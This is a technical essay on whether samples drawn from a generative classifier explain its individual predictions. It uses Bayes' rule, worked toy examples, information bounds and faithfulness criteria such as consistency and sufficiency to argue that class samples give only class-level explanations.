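# Whether samples from a generative classifier explain its individual predictions

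## Generative classifiers and two kinds of explanation

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a breed to a photograph of a dog or "toxic" to an online comment. A discriminative classifier learns only the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the label that makes the input most probable, after adjusting for how common each class is. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) dates the generative approach at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Deep discriminative networks displaced it after 2012, but it has returned with recent image and text generators, which model their inputs well enough to be worth using as classifiers.

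Unlike a discriminative classifier, a generative classifier can also produce new inputs of a class. Someone who wants to see what the model has learned about the label "Birman cat" can have it generate images of Birman cats. Some researchers regard this as a way of interpreting the classifier. A harder question is whether those images explain why the model labelled a particular photograph a Birman.

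### Bayes' rule and the evidence for a label

Let x stand for the input and y for a class. A generative classifier learns the class-conditional distribution p(x|y), which gives the probability of each possible input among the members of class y. It also needs the prior p(y), the share of cases that belong to y before anybody has looked at the input. (Simple counts of the training labels will do for this, according to LORIA's *Generative classification methods*, a teaching page from the French computing laboratory of that name.) Bayes' rule turns the two into the posterior p(y|x), the probability of the class given the input:

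p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′)

The denominator sums over all classes y′ and is the same for every class y, so the classifier predicts the class with the largest p(x|y) · p(y).

A toy classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using two yes-or-no features of a photograph, pointed ears and a sofa. In its model, 90% of cats have pointed ears and 60% are on a sofa, compared with 30% and 50% of dogs. The two features are independent within each class. A photograph with both features therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 among cats and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 among dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, the posterior for "cat" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.15), or about 0.78.

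The log-likelihood ratio, log p(x|cat) − log p(x|dog), measures how far the photograph itself favours one class over the other. Here it is the natural logarithm of 0.54 / 0.15, about 1.28. A value of zero would mean that the photograph gave no evidence either way. The prior enters separately. If dogs outnumbered cats three to one, it would subtract 1.10 from the total, and the posterior for "cat" would fall to 0.55 although the evidence in the photograph had not changed. In this toy case, the ratio also splits by feature. The ears contribute log(0.9 / 0.3), about 1.10, and the sofa log(0.6 / 0.5), about 0.18. The ears therefore account for most of the ratio, which is presumably what somebody who asked why this animal got the label "cat" would want to know.

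A discriminative classifier learns to map the photograph directly to the 0.78. It doesn't model p(x|cat), so it can't generate pictures of cats. Its outputs must also add up to one, so they can't distinguish an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither, as likelihoods can. Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, illustrate this with two inputs to a cat-and-dog classifier. For an ordinary picture that fits both classes, the likelihoods are 6.3 for cat and 6.1 for dog (these are densities, so they can exceed one). For a picture unrelated to either class, they are 0.014 and 0.017. Bayes' rule gives a nearly even posterior in both cases.

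The two kinds of classifier also have different training objectives. A discriminative classifier can lower its training error with any feature that predicts the label, including a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data without defining the class. A generative classifier has to model the whole of x. Li and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument, and their benchmark results support it. On Waterbirds, where a bird's species and its background sometimes clash, their generative classifier got 79.4% of images right in the group where it did worst, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary discriminative network. But they caution that a generative classifier that has learned both the shortcut and the defining features may not weigh them equally when it classifies an input.

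### Where p(x|y) comes from

The oldest methods assume that p(x|y) has a simple form. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent once the class is known, as in the toy example. Learning then means estimating how often each feature occurs in each class, and p(x|y) is the product of those frequencies.

Gaussian models suit inputs that are measurements. The best known, linear discriminant analysis, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. Each class has its own mean μ, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread and vary together. For two classes A and B, the log-likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B).

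A normalizing flow models p(x|y) with an invertible neural network, which maps an image to a latent code with as many numbers as the image has and can also run backwards from the code to the image. Each class has a simple Gaussian in the space of codes. To get p(x|y), one computes the density of the code under the Gaussian of class y and multiplies it by the absolute determinant of the network's Jacobian, which measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space at x. This gives the model's density exactly, but Mackowiak and colleagues report that flows trained on likelihood alone classify very poorly, so the researchers add a training term that rewards correct labels. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, raising the weight on this term from its lowest positive setting to its highest increased accuracy from 67.3% to 76.3%, but it also increased the model's error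 in describing images from 4.3 to 47.0 bits per dimension.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. In training, a clean image x receives random noise ε, which makes a noisy image x_t, where t says how much noise went in; a network ε_θ then has to predict ε from x_t and the class label. Nobody can compute p(x|y) for such a model directly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the denoising error in its place:

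log p(x|y) ≈ −E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² ] + C

E is the average over noise levels and noise draws, and C is the same for every class. Because of the minus sign, a small error means a high probability, so the predicted class is the one whose label helps most in predicting the noise. The expression is doubly approximate because it simplifies a lower bound on log p(x|y). With a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, the method still reached 79.1% accuracy there, slightly above the 77.7% of ResNet-101, a standard discriminative network. The error for a single label varies widely from one noise draw to the next, but the difference in error between two labels, such as "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" for an image of a Great Pyrenees dog, varies much less. The method therefore uses the same noise for every class, and it estimates the log-likelihood ratio between two classes well but not their individual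 likelihoods.

Autoregressive models, which include large language models, split the input into a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and predict each token from those before it. The logarithm of p(x|y) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to these tokens. For text, the 2025 classifier of Li and colleagues replaces the usual start-of-text marker with a class token. It scores the whole text once per class and picks the class with the highest total.

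### Drawing a class sample

A class sample is an input drawn from p(x|y) without reference to the input being classified. Naive Bayes draws each feature separately, at its frequency in the class, and a Gaussian model draws a random point from the class's Gaussian. For a flow, one draws a code from the class's Gaussian and runs the network backwards. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, conditioned on the class label, and an autoregressive model starts from the class token and draws one token after another. Users of image generators often add guidance, which changes the sampling to exaggerate the effect of the class label. Guided pictures tend to look more like textbook members of the class, but they no longer come from p(x|y), the distribution the classifier uses to score inputs.

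Samples differ from prototypes, which are examples, real or generated, meant to stand for a whole class. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), describes prototypes as instances representative of a dataset or a class. One natural choice of prototype is the most probable input. For the toy cats, that is the animal with pointed ears on a sofa, which has probability 0.54. Samples from the class also show the variation that this prototype leaves out, since one cat in ten lacks pointed ears and four in ten have no sofa.

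The gap between a class's densest point and its typical samples becomes extreme with large inputs. In the flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, a code has 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and each class is a Gaussian with a variance of one in every direction. The density is highest at the centre, but practically every sample lies about 388 units away from it (the square root of 150,528), because small deviations in so many directions add up. An image decoded from the centre might represent the class fairly well, but sampling would in practice never produce it.

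### Explaining a class and explaining a decision

The distinction between explaining a model's general behavior and explaining a single prediction is older than modern image generators. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) complained that the usual methods gave only an "ensemble view", which ranks features by their usefulness across a whole dataset but doesn't show which ones mattered for a single data point. They credit decision trees with already explaining individual cases, and discuss work from 2008 and earlier that measured how leaving out features changed a prediction.

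Baehrens and colleagues proposed the explanation vector as a remedy. For a two-class problem, it is the gradient of the predicted class probability at a given input. Each entry shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in one feature would move the prediction. They tried it on a classifier that predicted whether a compound causes mutations, using 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Over the test compounds as a whole, a group of atoms called an epoxide pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". But for nearly all the steroids that contained an epoxide, the gradient for that feature was just below zero, and chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the group's mutagenic effect. A class-level explanation that epoxides count towards mutagenicity would therefore have been wrong for a steroid.

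One weakness of gradients is that the explanation vector is zero at the centre of a cluster, where the class probability peaks, so it gives no direction there. Still, the vector is the right sort of explanation, and it applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones because it concerns the label the model gave, not the true one. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model in fact used. An attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the prediction. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that the model would label differently. Baehrens and colleagues produced something close to a counterfactual when they moved images of a handwritten "two" along its explanation vector until some of them turned into an "eight", which showed the strokes whose absence had made the digit a two.

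Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both kinds of explanation in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, using a discriminative image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. To make a class picture, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to make the score of one class as high as possible, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. To make a saliency map, they took a given photograph and computed how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the class score. They write that the picture depicts the network's notion of a class and is "not specific to any particular image", while the map applies to one image.

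Simonyan and colleagues' class picture is the closest precursor of the class sample, but it is the result of a maximisation, like the most probable input, and the network behind it has no distribution over images to sample from. They maximised the raw score of the class instead of its posterior because an image can reach a high posterior merely by scoring low on all the other classes, and the pictures they got by maximising the posterior were less striking. Using the raw score gives a better picture of the class, but it leaves out the other classes, which the decision also depends on. A sample from p(x|cat) has the same limitation because it is drawn without reference to dogs or any other class.

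Here, a class-level explanation describes what the model associates with a class, and is the same for every input that gets that label. An instance-level explanation describes what in one particular input led to its label. The literature often uses "global" and "local" for roughly this distinction. It is easy to mistake a class-level explanation for an instance-level one. Poché and colleagues report a case in which one group had a method for finding the training examples most responsible for a given prediction, and a second group objected that the results were closer to class-level explanations than to instance-level ones.

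### The claim

The statement at issue comes from an appendix to the 2025 paper. Having watched a classifier of hair colour draw more blond men as its training went on, Li and colleagues list an additional advantage of generative classifiers: "generating samples is a built-in interpretability method". They then qualify it. That the model generates a feature is, in their words, "sufficient but not necessary" to show that it uses the feature for classification. On this view a feature that turns up in the samples is one the classifier uses, whereas a feature missing from the samples may or may not be in use. (The first half is open to test with quite small models.)

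For the claim about interpretability, they cite the 2023 diffusion paper. Its appendix argues that generative classifiers are easier to visualise than discriminative ones, but its experiment reconstructs the photograph to be classified under different captions rather than drawing class samples. Mackowiak and colleagues also suggest that generative classifiers may count as intrinsically explainable, but they mostly mean heatmaps and plots computed for a given image. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) makes a related claim in its title about an autoregressive image model.

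The term "built-in" has some merit. A standing objection to generated examples as explanations is that they use one model to explain another, so an oddity in the picture may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Poché and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer real examples. The objection does not apply to a generative classifier, because the same distribution produces the samples and scores the input. The appendix also makes only a limited claim. It describes using samples to audit what a classifier has learned about hair colour and gender, which is a class-level purpose, and does not state that a sample explains the label of a given photograph. But "being used for classification" can mean used in general or used in this case, and a reader with a photograph and a doubtful label will naturally take it in the second sense.

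For samples to explain in that second sense, what they convey would have to differ between inputs whenever the reasons differ. A Birman recognised by the dark patches on its face needs a different explanation from a Birman photographed from behind and recognised by its coat. The samples would also have to single out the features that moved the log-likelihood ratio for the photograph being classified, so that removing or altering those features in the photograph changed the ratio accordingly. And because each sample is a complete picture, with ears, sofa and wallpaper together, the viewer would need some way to tell which features those were. For the toy photograph, the viewer would have to work out from a set of sampled cat pictures that the ears supplied about six times as much evidence as the sofa.

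## Mathematical argument: inputs with the same label get the same explanation

When a classifier gives two photographs the same label for different reasons, class samples cannot reflect the difference, because the generator receives only the label. The photograph affects only the choice of class, so any other photograph with the same label would lead to samples from the same class. A user could still mistake a sample for an explanation of the individual prediction, because it appears in response to a photograph.

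### How much a sample can reveal about the input

Let ŷ be the label that the classifier gives to input x. A class sample s then has the probability

p(s|x) = p(s|ŷ)

and x no longer appears on the right-hand side. Statisticians say that the sample and the input are independent given the label. If somebody knows the model and already has the label, the sample tells them nothing further about the input. Nor does it tell them anything about quantities that follow from the input, such as how much each feature added to the log-likelihood ratio.

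The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, use it to score explanations of text classifiers. What they call relevance is the mutual information between input and explanation, and what they call informativeness is the mutual information between label and explanation. For a highlighted phrase these can be very different numbers, because the phrase reveals part of the text as well as hinting at the label. For a class sample they are the same number, because whatever a sample reveals about the input it reveals by way of the label. Writing X, Ŷ and S for the input, label and sample as random quantities, and K for the number of classes,

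I(X; S) = I(Ŷ; S) ≤ H(Ŷ) ≤ log₂ K

where H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the label before anybody has seen the input. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that no later step can restore information that an earlier step has thrown away.

The bound is 1 bit for two classes and about 10 bits for 1,000, but it is lower when some labels are more common than others. For example, if a two-class model gives nine inputs in ten the same label, H(Ŷ) is only 0.47 bits. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the bound. A million sampled Birmans would identify the label as "Birman" but add nothing else about the photograph. Even the 10 bits only identify the label, which the user has already read, so the user gains less than the bound suggests. Showing samples of the runner-up class as well would help somewhat. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 ordered pairs of winner and runner-up,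 which raises the bound to about 20 bits. This doesn't help with two classes, because the runner-up is always the other class.

This argument limits only what samples reveal about the input. Someone who doesn't know what the classifier associates with Birmans might learn a good deal about the model from a hundred sampled Birmans, but they would learn the same things whichever Birman photograph they started from. Poché and colleagues list prototypes among the global explanations, and class samples are global explanations too.

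### Two inputs with one label and different reasons

A small example shows what gets lost. A classifier has two equally common classes, A and B, and three yes-or-no features that are independent within each class. As with the toy cats, the log-likelihood ratio splits by feature, here for A over B:

| Feature | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Contribution if present | Contribution if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
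| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | +1.79 | −0.31 |

The input (1,1,0) has features 1 and 2 but not 3. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 in class A and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0855 in class B, which gives a posterior for A of 0.855. The input (1,0,1) has features 1 and 3 but not 2. Its probabilities are 0.054 in class A and 0.0405 in class B, and its posterior for A is 0.57. Both get label A, but on different evidence. In the first input, the presence of feature 2 contributes 2.08 in favour of A, and the absence of feature 3 contributes 0.31 against it. In the second, the presence of feature 3 contributes 1.79 in favour of A, which outweighs the 1.50 against it from the absence of feature 2.

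The samples are the same for both inputs. Nine in ten have feature 1, eight in ten have feature 2 and three in ten have feature 3. They are a fair guide to (1,1,0), since about half of them are exact copies of it. They are misleading for (1,0,1), because most have feature 2, which this input lacks, and only one in twenty matches the input.

In this example the classifier gives label A to exactly those inputs that have feature 2, feature 3 or both. A list of the three contributions would distinguish these three routes to the label, and it carries 1.62 bits about the input. One class sample carries about 0.44 bits, and no number of them can carry more than 1. (More bits are not always better. A copy of the input would carry all 2.09 bits and explain nothing.)

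Baehrens and colleagues found a similar case in real measurements. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 100 of the 150 flowers in Fisher's iris data to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. Their explanation vectors showed that *setosa* flowers were labelled "not versicolor" because their petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and *virginica* flowers because their petals were larger. A generative classifier with the same two classes would produce the same mixture of small-petalled and large-petalled flowers to explain either species' label.

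### Chance differences between draws

An image generator will produce different pictures for two photographs with the same label, but these differences come from random sampling and carry no information about the photographs. Two pictures drawn for the same photograph would differ just as much on average. In the three-feature example, two draws from class A differ in an average of 0.92 features out of three, whether they are drawn for the same input or for two different inputs.

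*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a measure for each of these comparisons. Identity is the average difference between two explanations of the same input, and separability is the average difference between explanations of different inputs. For inputs with label A, both are 0.92, so chance accounts for all of the separability, which would otherwise suggest that the explanations depend on the input.

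Fixing the random seed removes the chance differences. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) does this when an explanation method is random. With a fixed seed, every photograph with the label "Birman" gets exactly the same picture. One could also compute the seed from the photograph. This would technically break the independence, because each photograph would then get its own fixed picture. But the differences between the pictures would still have nothing to do with the reasons for the label.

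### What a viewer could work out from samples

The independence argument assumes that the person reading the explanation knows the model. Real users don't, and they see the photograph as well as the samples, so a defender of class samples could say that users can combine the two.

In principle, a viewer with enough samples of both classes in the three-feature example could count how often each feature occurs, fill in the table above and read off the contributions for any input. But for (1,0,1), the true log-likelihood ratio is 0.29, and an estimate from 100 samples of each class has a standard error of about 0.5, so the viewer could easily get the sign wrong. Reducing the standard error to half the ratio takes about 1,200 samples of each class, mainly because feature 3 appears in only one in twenty B samples. The viewer also needs the samples of B, which someone asking about label A may never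 see. And the calculation requires a list of countable features that are independent within each class. Cat pictures don't come with such a list, and dividing the ratio among the parts of a real image is a separate problem.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a test along these lines. It builds a new predictor from the explanation alone and checks how well this predictor does on inputs that weren't used to make the explanation. Class samples might do well on it, since they could serve as training data for a copy of the classifier. But a good copy can still be wrong about particular decisions. In the three-feature example, a copy that looked only at feature 2 would agree with the original on about 95% of inputs. It would be wrong on those with feature 3 but not feature 2, such as (1,0,1). A high score would therefore support samples as an explanation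 of the model, but not as an explanation of why (1,0,1) got its label.

### When identical explanations are a fault

It doesn't follow that different inputs must always have different explanations, although one well-defined standard requires exactly that. In a master's thesis, Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, set out three axioms for comparing methods that explain a prediction by scoring its features. The identity axiom requires identical inputs to have identical explanations, and the stability axiom requires similar inputs to have similar ones. The separability axiom states that "non-identical objects can not have identical explanations". If d measures distance, and inputs a and b have feature vectors x and explanations ε, then

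d(x_a, x_b) ≠ 0 ⟹ d(ε_a, ε_b) > 0

Honegger gives the example of a model that flags credit card transactions as fraud. If it flags two different transactions, their feature scores must differ somewhere. In practice he treats the axioms as matters of degree, so a method might satisfy separability in 95% of cases. He suggests testing separability by looking for duplicate explanations.

Honegger wrote the axioms for feature scores, but one can also apply them to class samples drawn with a fixed seed. Identity holds, and so does stability, which for a classifier means that the explanations of inputs with the same label should fall into one cluster. Here each cluster is a single point. Separability, which requires different inputs to have different explanations, fails badly. The three-feature example has eight possible inputs, six with label A and two with label B, so 16 of the 28 pairs of inputs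 share an explanation.

The objection to separability is that some pairs of different inputs ought to share an explanation. The inputs (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) differ only in feature 1, which contributes nothing to the ratio. The classifier gave them the same label on the same evidence, so explanations that differed would have to mention something irrelevant. Honegger describes a similar case, in which two fraudulent transactions differ only in the weather, and accepts that the same explanation is correct for both. To save the axiom, he assumes that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs, which rules out features like the weather. That is a strong assumption for image classifiers, since any two photographs differ in thousands of pixels that have no bearing on the label. Separability is also too easy to satisfy. Pictures generated with a seed computed from the photograph would pass,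 as long as no two of them were identical.

A better requirement is that inputs should have different explanations when the classifier labelled them on different evidence. Class samples fail this requirement too, because (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) get the same samples. However, inputs can share an explanation if the reader can use it to pick out the evidence in each one. The rule "A if feature 2 or feature 3 is present" is the same for every input, but somebody who reads it next to (1,0,1) can see that feature 3 was responsible. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar point about decision trees, which can explain every prediction at once if they are small enough to understand as a whole. With class samples, the reader has to work out the rule first.

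### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues split faithfulness into two properties that allow inputs to share explanations. Their example is a classifier that names the biome in a landscape photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that other pictures with the explanation "contains a zebra" also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency requires the same of any picture that in fact contains a zebra, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For a classifier f and an explanation method e, the scores at input x are

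consistency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ )

where x′ is a random input of the kind the classifier meets in use.

If each class has its own fixed set of samples, consistency is always 1. Two inputs get the same set only if they have the same label, so the condition in the formula guarantees the result. Sets of random noise would also score 1, as long as each class had a different set. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of a certain way of guessing the label from the explanation. Consistency can therefore show whether an explanation reveals the label, but an explanation that only states the label would also score 1.

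Researchers have found this problem in other kinds of explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes how a network trained to select the important parts of an input can use its selection as a code for the prediction. It proposes a scoring method, EVAL-X, to detect such codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way to evade EVAL-X for text classifiers. The researchers made explanations of 10 to 100 tokens using a ratio of how likely tokens are under each label. They used nothing from the model being explained except its predicted labels, yet EVAL-X did not flag the explanations at any length in that range.

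Sufficiency is harder to satisfy by accident, because we must first decide when an explanation applies to another input. Dasgupta and colleagues require this to depend only on the input, not on its true or predicted label, and ideally a person should be able to check it. Anyone can check whether a picture contains zebras, but it is much less clear when a set of sampled cats applies to a photograph. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two rules for explanations that consist of a prototype. The prototype could apply to every input within some distance of it, or to every input for which it is the nearest prototype.

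Neither rule works in the three-feature example. Suppose that a set of samples applies to any input that matches one of them exactly. A large enough set from class A contains all eight possible inputs, including (1,0,0), which the classifier labels B. The set therefore applies to every input, and its sufficiency is the share of inputs with label A, about 0.50. Now suppose that each class has one prototype, its most probable input, and that the prototype nearest to an input applies to it. The prototypes are (1,1,0) for A and (1,0,0) for B. The classifier labels (1,0,1) A, but this input differs from A's prototype in two features and from B's in only one, so B's prototype applies to it.

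A much shorter explanation for (1,1,0) is "feature 2 is present", and for (1,0,1) it is "feature 3 is present". Each has a sufficiency of 1, since every input with either feature gets label A. The two explanations differ, as do the reasons the inputs get label A, while (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) can share the explanation "feature 2 is present".

Explanations that recur can also be tested. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate consistency and sufficiency by comparing the labels of inputs that share an explanation, so each explanation must occur at least twice. If every input has its own explanation, no finite number of cases can distinguish a method with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5. In their example, a classifier judges whether film reviews are positive. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model gave estimates of 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Highlighting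 every word gave estimates of 0.0 for both because no two reviews in the test had the same words, although the true value is 1 by definition. A method that fully met Honegger's separability axiom would have the same problem. Class samples, by contrast, provide only K explanations, so their consistency is very easy to verify, but the result is known in advance.

### Explanations that some inputs of a class share

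*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) presents a method that lets inputs share an explanation without applying it to the whole class. The method works on any classifier of tabular data. The paper's motivating example is a bank's model that rejects some loan applications because of low income and high debt, and others because of an unstable employment history. A class-level explanation would contain both patterns, while an instance-level one should show which one applied to a given applicant.

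The method uses topic models, which statisticians use to find recurring themes in collections of documents. It collects many inputs and the classifier's labels for them. It turns each input into an artificial document whose "words" are the label and ranges of feature values, such as an income band, and it repeats a word more often if that range is common in the class. A topic model then finds topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, such as low income, high debt and the label "rejected". The global explanation of a class is the list of topics in which its label is prominent. For a single input, the method estimates the mixture of topics in its document, and the local explanation is the topics with more than a negligible share.

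Class samples resemble the global half of this scheme. The local half adds a selection of topics that depends on the input. With ten topics there are up to 1,024 possible selections, so a local explanation can carry up to 10 bits about the input even when the classifier has only two labels. For the irises, two topics would be enough, one for small petals and one for large, and each flower would get the topic that matches its petals.

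Georgara and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which every case came from a known pattern. They scored how well the most probable topic for a case matched its true pattern on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across nine datasets. The match got worse as the number of patterns grew, falling from 0.71 with four patterns to 0.56 with twenty on data with ten features and two labels. These scores measure how well the method recovers the patterns in the data. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the neural network being explained may have learned something other than those patterns.

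On four public datasets, Georgara and colleagues compared the features in the topics with those ranked as influential by SHAP, a widely used attribution method. They report that the topics missed fewer than three of SHAP's features for most cases in every dataset. Their table supports this for loans, wine and air quality, but not for lung cancer, where the topics missed three or more in about four out of five cases. Overlap is also a lenient test, because the topics can contain many more features than SHAP's list. On the loan data, they contained an average of 9.6 features per case, compared with 5.3 for SHAP.

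The word weighting shares a flaw with class samples. A word counts for more if it is common within the class, regardless of how common it is in other classes. In the three-feature example, the presence of feature 1 would get full weight in the documents of both classes, although it contributes nothing to any decision.

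## Mathematical argument: samples and decisions can differ

Class samples alone can't explain a particular prediction, but they might still show which features a classifier uses in general. Li and colleagues claim roughly this when they say that generating a feature is sufficient to show that the classifier uses it. Their claim requires a close connection between what a model generates and what determines its labels, but Bayes' rule connects the two only loosely.

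### What cancels out of a decision

Solving Bayes' rule for the class-conditional distribution gives

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

The new term is the marginal p(x), the distribution of inputs over all classes together. Class samples depend on both the posterior and the marginal, whereas the label depends only on the posterior. One can therefore take the posterior of an existing classifier, combine it with a different marginal, and get a second generative classifier that gives every input the same posterior but generates different samples. (The prior p(y) is then the average of p(y|x) over the new marginal.)

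The samples can change a great deal even when the posteriors stay the same. In the three-feature example, feature 2 is the strongest evidence for class A, and 80% of class A samples have it. Suppose a second classifier has the same posteriors but a marginal in which about 80% of inputs have feature 3 without feature 2, 18% have neither, 1% have feature 2 without feature 3, and 1% have both. The two classes are still equally common, and feature 2 still adds 2.08 to the log-likelihood ratio when present and subtracts 1.50 when absent. But only 4% of class A samples now have feature 2, and 93% have feature 3, up from 30%. Someone who saw only the samples would think the two classifiers used different features to recognise class A, although they give the same posteriors for every input.

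In practice, developers can't choose the marginal p(x) freely, because training pushes it towards the distribution of the training data. Two models that fitted the data perfectly would generate the same samples. But those samples would look just like the training examples of each class, so anyone with access to the data could look at the examples instead. Samples show something specific to the model only where the model differs from the data, and that difference may be in the marginal, which doesn't affect any decision.

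### A classifier that mostly generates something else

Li and colleagues describe a more drastic construction, to explain how one of their classifiers could be accurate while it still generated visibly flawed pictures. They blend every class with the same unrelated distribution:

p̃(x|y) = λ · p(x|y) + (1 − λ) · p_other(x)

To draw a sample from the blend, one draws from the original class with probability λ and from the unrelated distribution otherwise.

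Suppose that an input has a likelihood of 0.8 under class A and 0.2 under class B, that its density under the unrelated distribution is 0.5, and that λ is 0.01. The new likelihoods are

class A: 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.503

class B: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.497

The classifier still predicts class A, although 99% of the samples from either class now come from the unrelated distribution. If the original model generated cats and dogs and the unrelated distribution consists of pictures of bridges, a request for 100 cats would produce about 99 bridges. With equal priors, the label also stays the same for every other input, because the unrelated term adds the same amount to both likelihoods, and multiplying by λ shrinks the difference between them without changing its sign.

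Li and colleagues state that the blend has the same accuracy as the original. This is guaranteed only if the classes are equally common, a condition they don't mention at that point. With unequal priors, the unrelated term favours the more common class. For example, if class A has a prior of 0.49, the original classifier still assigns label A, because the product of likelihood and prior is 0.392 for A and 0.102 for B. For the blend, the products are 0.246 and 0.253, so the label changes to B. With equal priors, the two classifiers agree on every label, but the posterior for A falls from 0.80 to 0.503, barely above chance.

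Both problems disappear if the unrelated distribution never produces the kind of input that the classifier is used on. Suppose it generates only television static. A cat photograph then has practically zero density under it, so both likelihoods shrink to a hundredth of their former size and their ratio stays the same. Every photograph keeps its label and its posterior, whatever the priors, even though 99 samples in 100 are static.

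Nobody would build such a model on purpose, but its score on the usual measure of fit would hardly differ from the original's. The blend gives every input at least a hundredth of its original likelihood, so it needs at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, more bits to describe a photograph. The best-fitting flow of Mackowiak and colleagues needs about 647,000 bits per photograph, at 4.3 bits per colour value. Anyone who looked at the samples would notice the static, but they couldn't infer from it that the classifier labels photographs badly or ignores ears and coats. The construction therefore supports half of what Li and colleagues say about samples, that a classifier can use a feature it rarely generates.

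### Features that every class shares

They also state that generating a feature is sufficient to show that the classifier uses it. A counterexample is a feature that occurs in 95% of the samples of each class, such as visible fur in pictures of cats and dogs. If the features are independent within each class, it contributes log(0.95 / 0.95) = log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood ratio, like feature 1 in the three-feature example. The classifier therefore doesn't use visible fur to choose between cat and dog, even though nearly every cat the model generates has it.

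Most of what a sampled picture shows is probably of this kind. Rearranging the identity above gives p(x|y) / p(x) = p(y|x) / p(y), and since p(y|x) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / p(y). With 1,000 equally common classes, knowing the class can make a photograph at most 1,000 times more probable, which saves at most about 10 of the 647,000 bits. The remaining bits describe details that the model would have to encode whatever the class, such as the light and the pattern of the carpet.

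One fix is to compare samples from the different classes and count only the features whose frequency differs. This works if the features are independent within each class, but a feature's appearing more often in one class's samples can then mean that the classifier relies on it less. In the hair-colour classifier, suppose that men make up 2% of the samples labelled "blond" and 50% of the others. Being a man then contributes log(0.02 / 0.5), or −3.2, to the evidence for "blond". If the share of men among the blond samples rises to 50%, the contribution becomes zero. Seeing more blond men therefore suggests that the classifier relies less on gender. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own samples, although it also depends on how many men the other class generates.

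If the features are not independent, comparing frequencies can give the wrong size for a contribution or miss a feature entirely. In the second version of the three-feature example, 93% of class A samples and 68% of class B samples have feature 3. Comparing these frequencies gives a contribution of 0.31, but the real contribution is still 1.79.

### Features that matter but look the same in every class

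Let s be +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and let n and e be independent Gaussian noise, where e has a variance of 1. The classifier sees two measurements:

x1 = s + n + e

x2 = n

The second measurement is pure noise and has the same distribution in both classes. A viewer who compared the x2 values in a million samples of A with those in a million samples of B would find no difference. But subtracting it from the first removes the noise they share, because x1 − x2 = s + e. This difference is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, so

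log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = ½(x1 − x2 + 1)² − ½(x1 − x2 − 1)² = 2(x1 − x2)

The classifier gives x1 and x2 equal and opposite weights. If n has a variance of 9 and the classes are equally common, the best classifier that uses only x1 is right 62% of the time. One that uses only x2 can do no better than chance, but the best one that uses both is right 84% of the time.

For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 3, the log-likelihood ratio is −2, and the label is B. x1 alone favors A, since 2 is closer to the class A mean of +1 than to the class B mean of −1. If x2 had been 0, the ratio would have been +4 and the label A.

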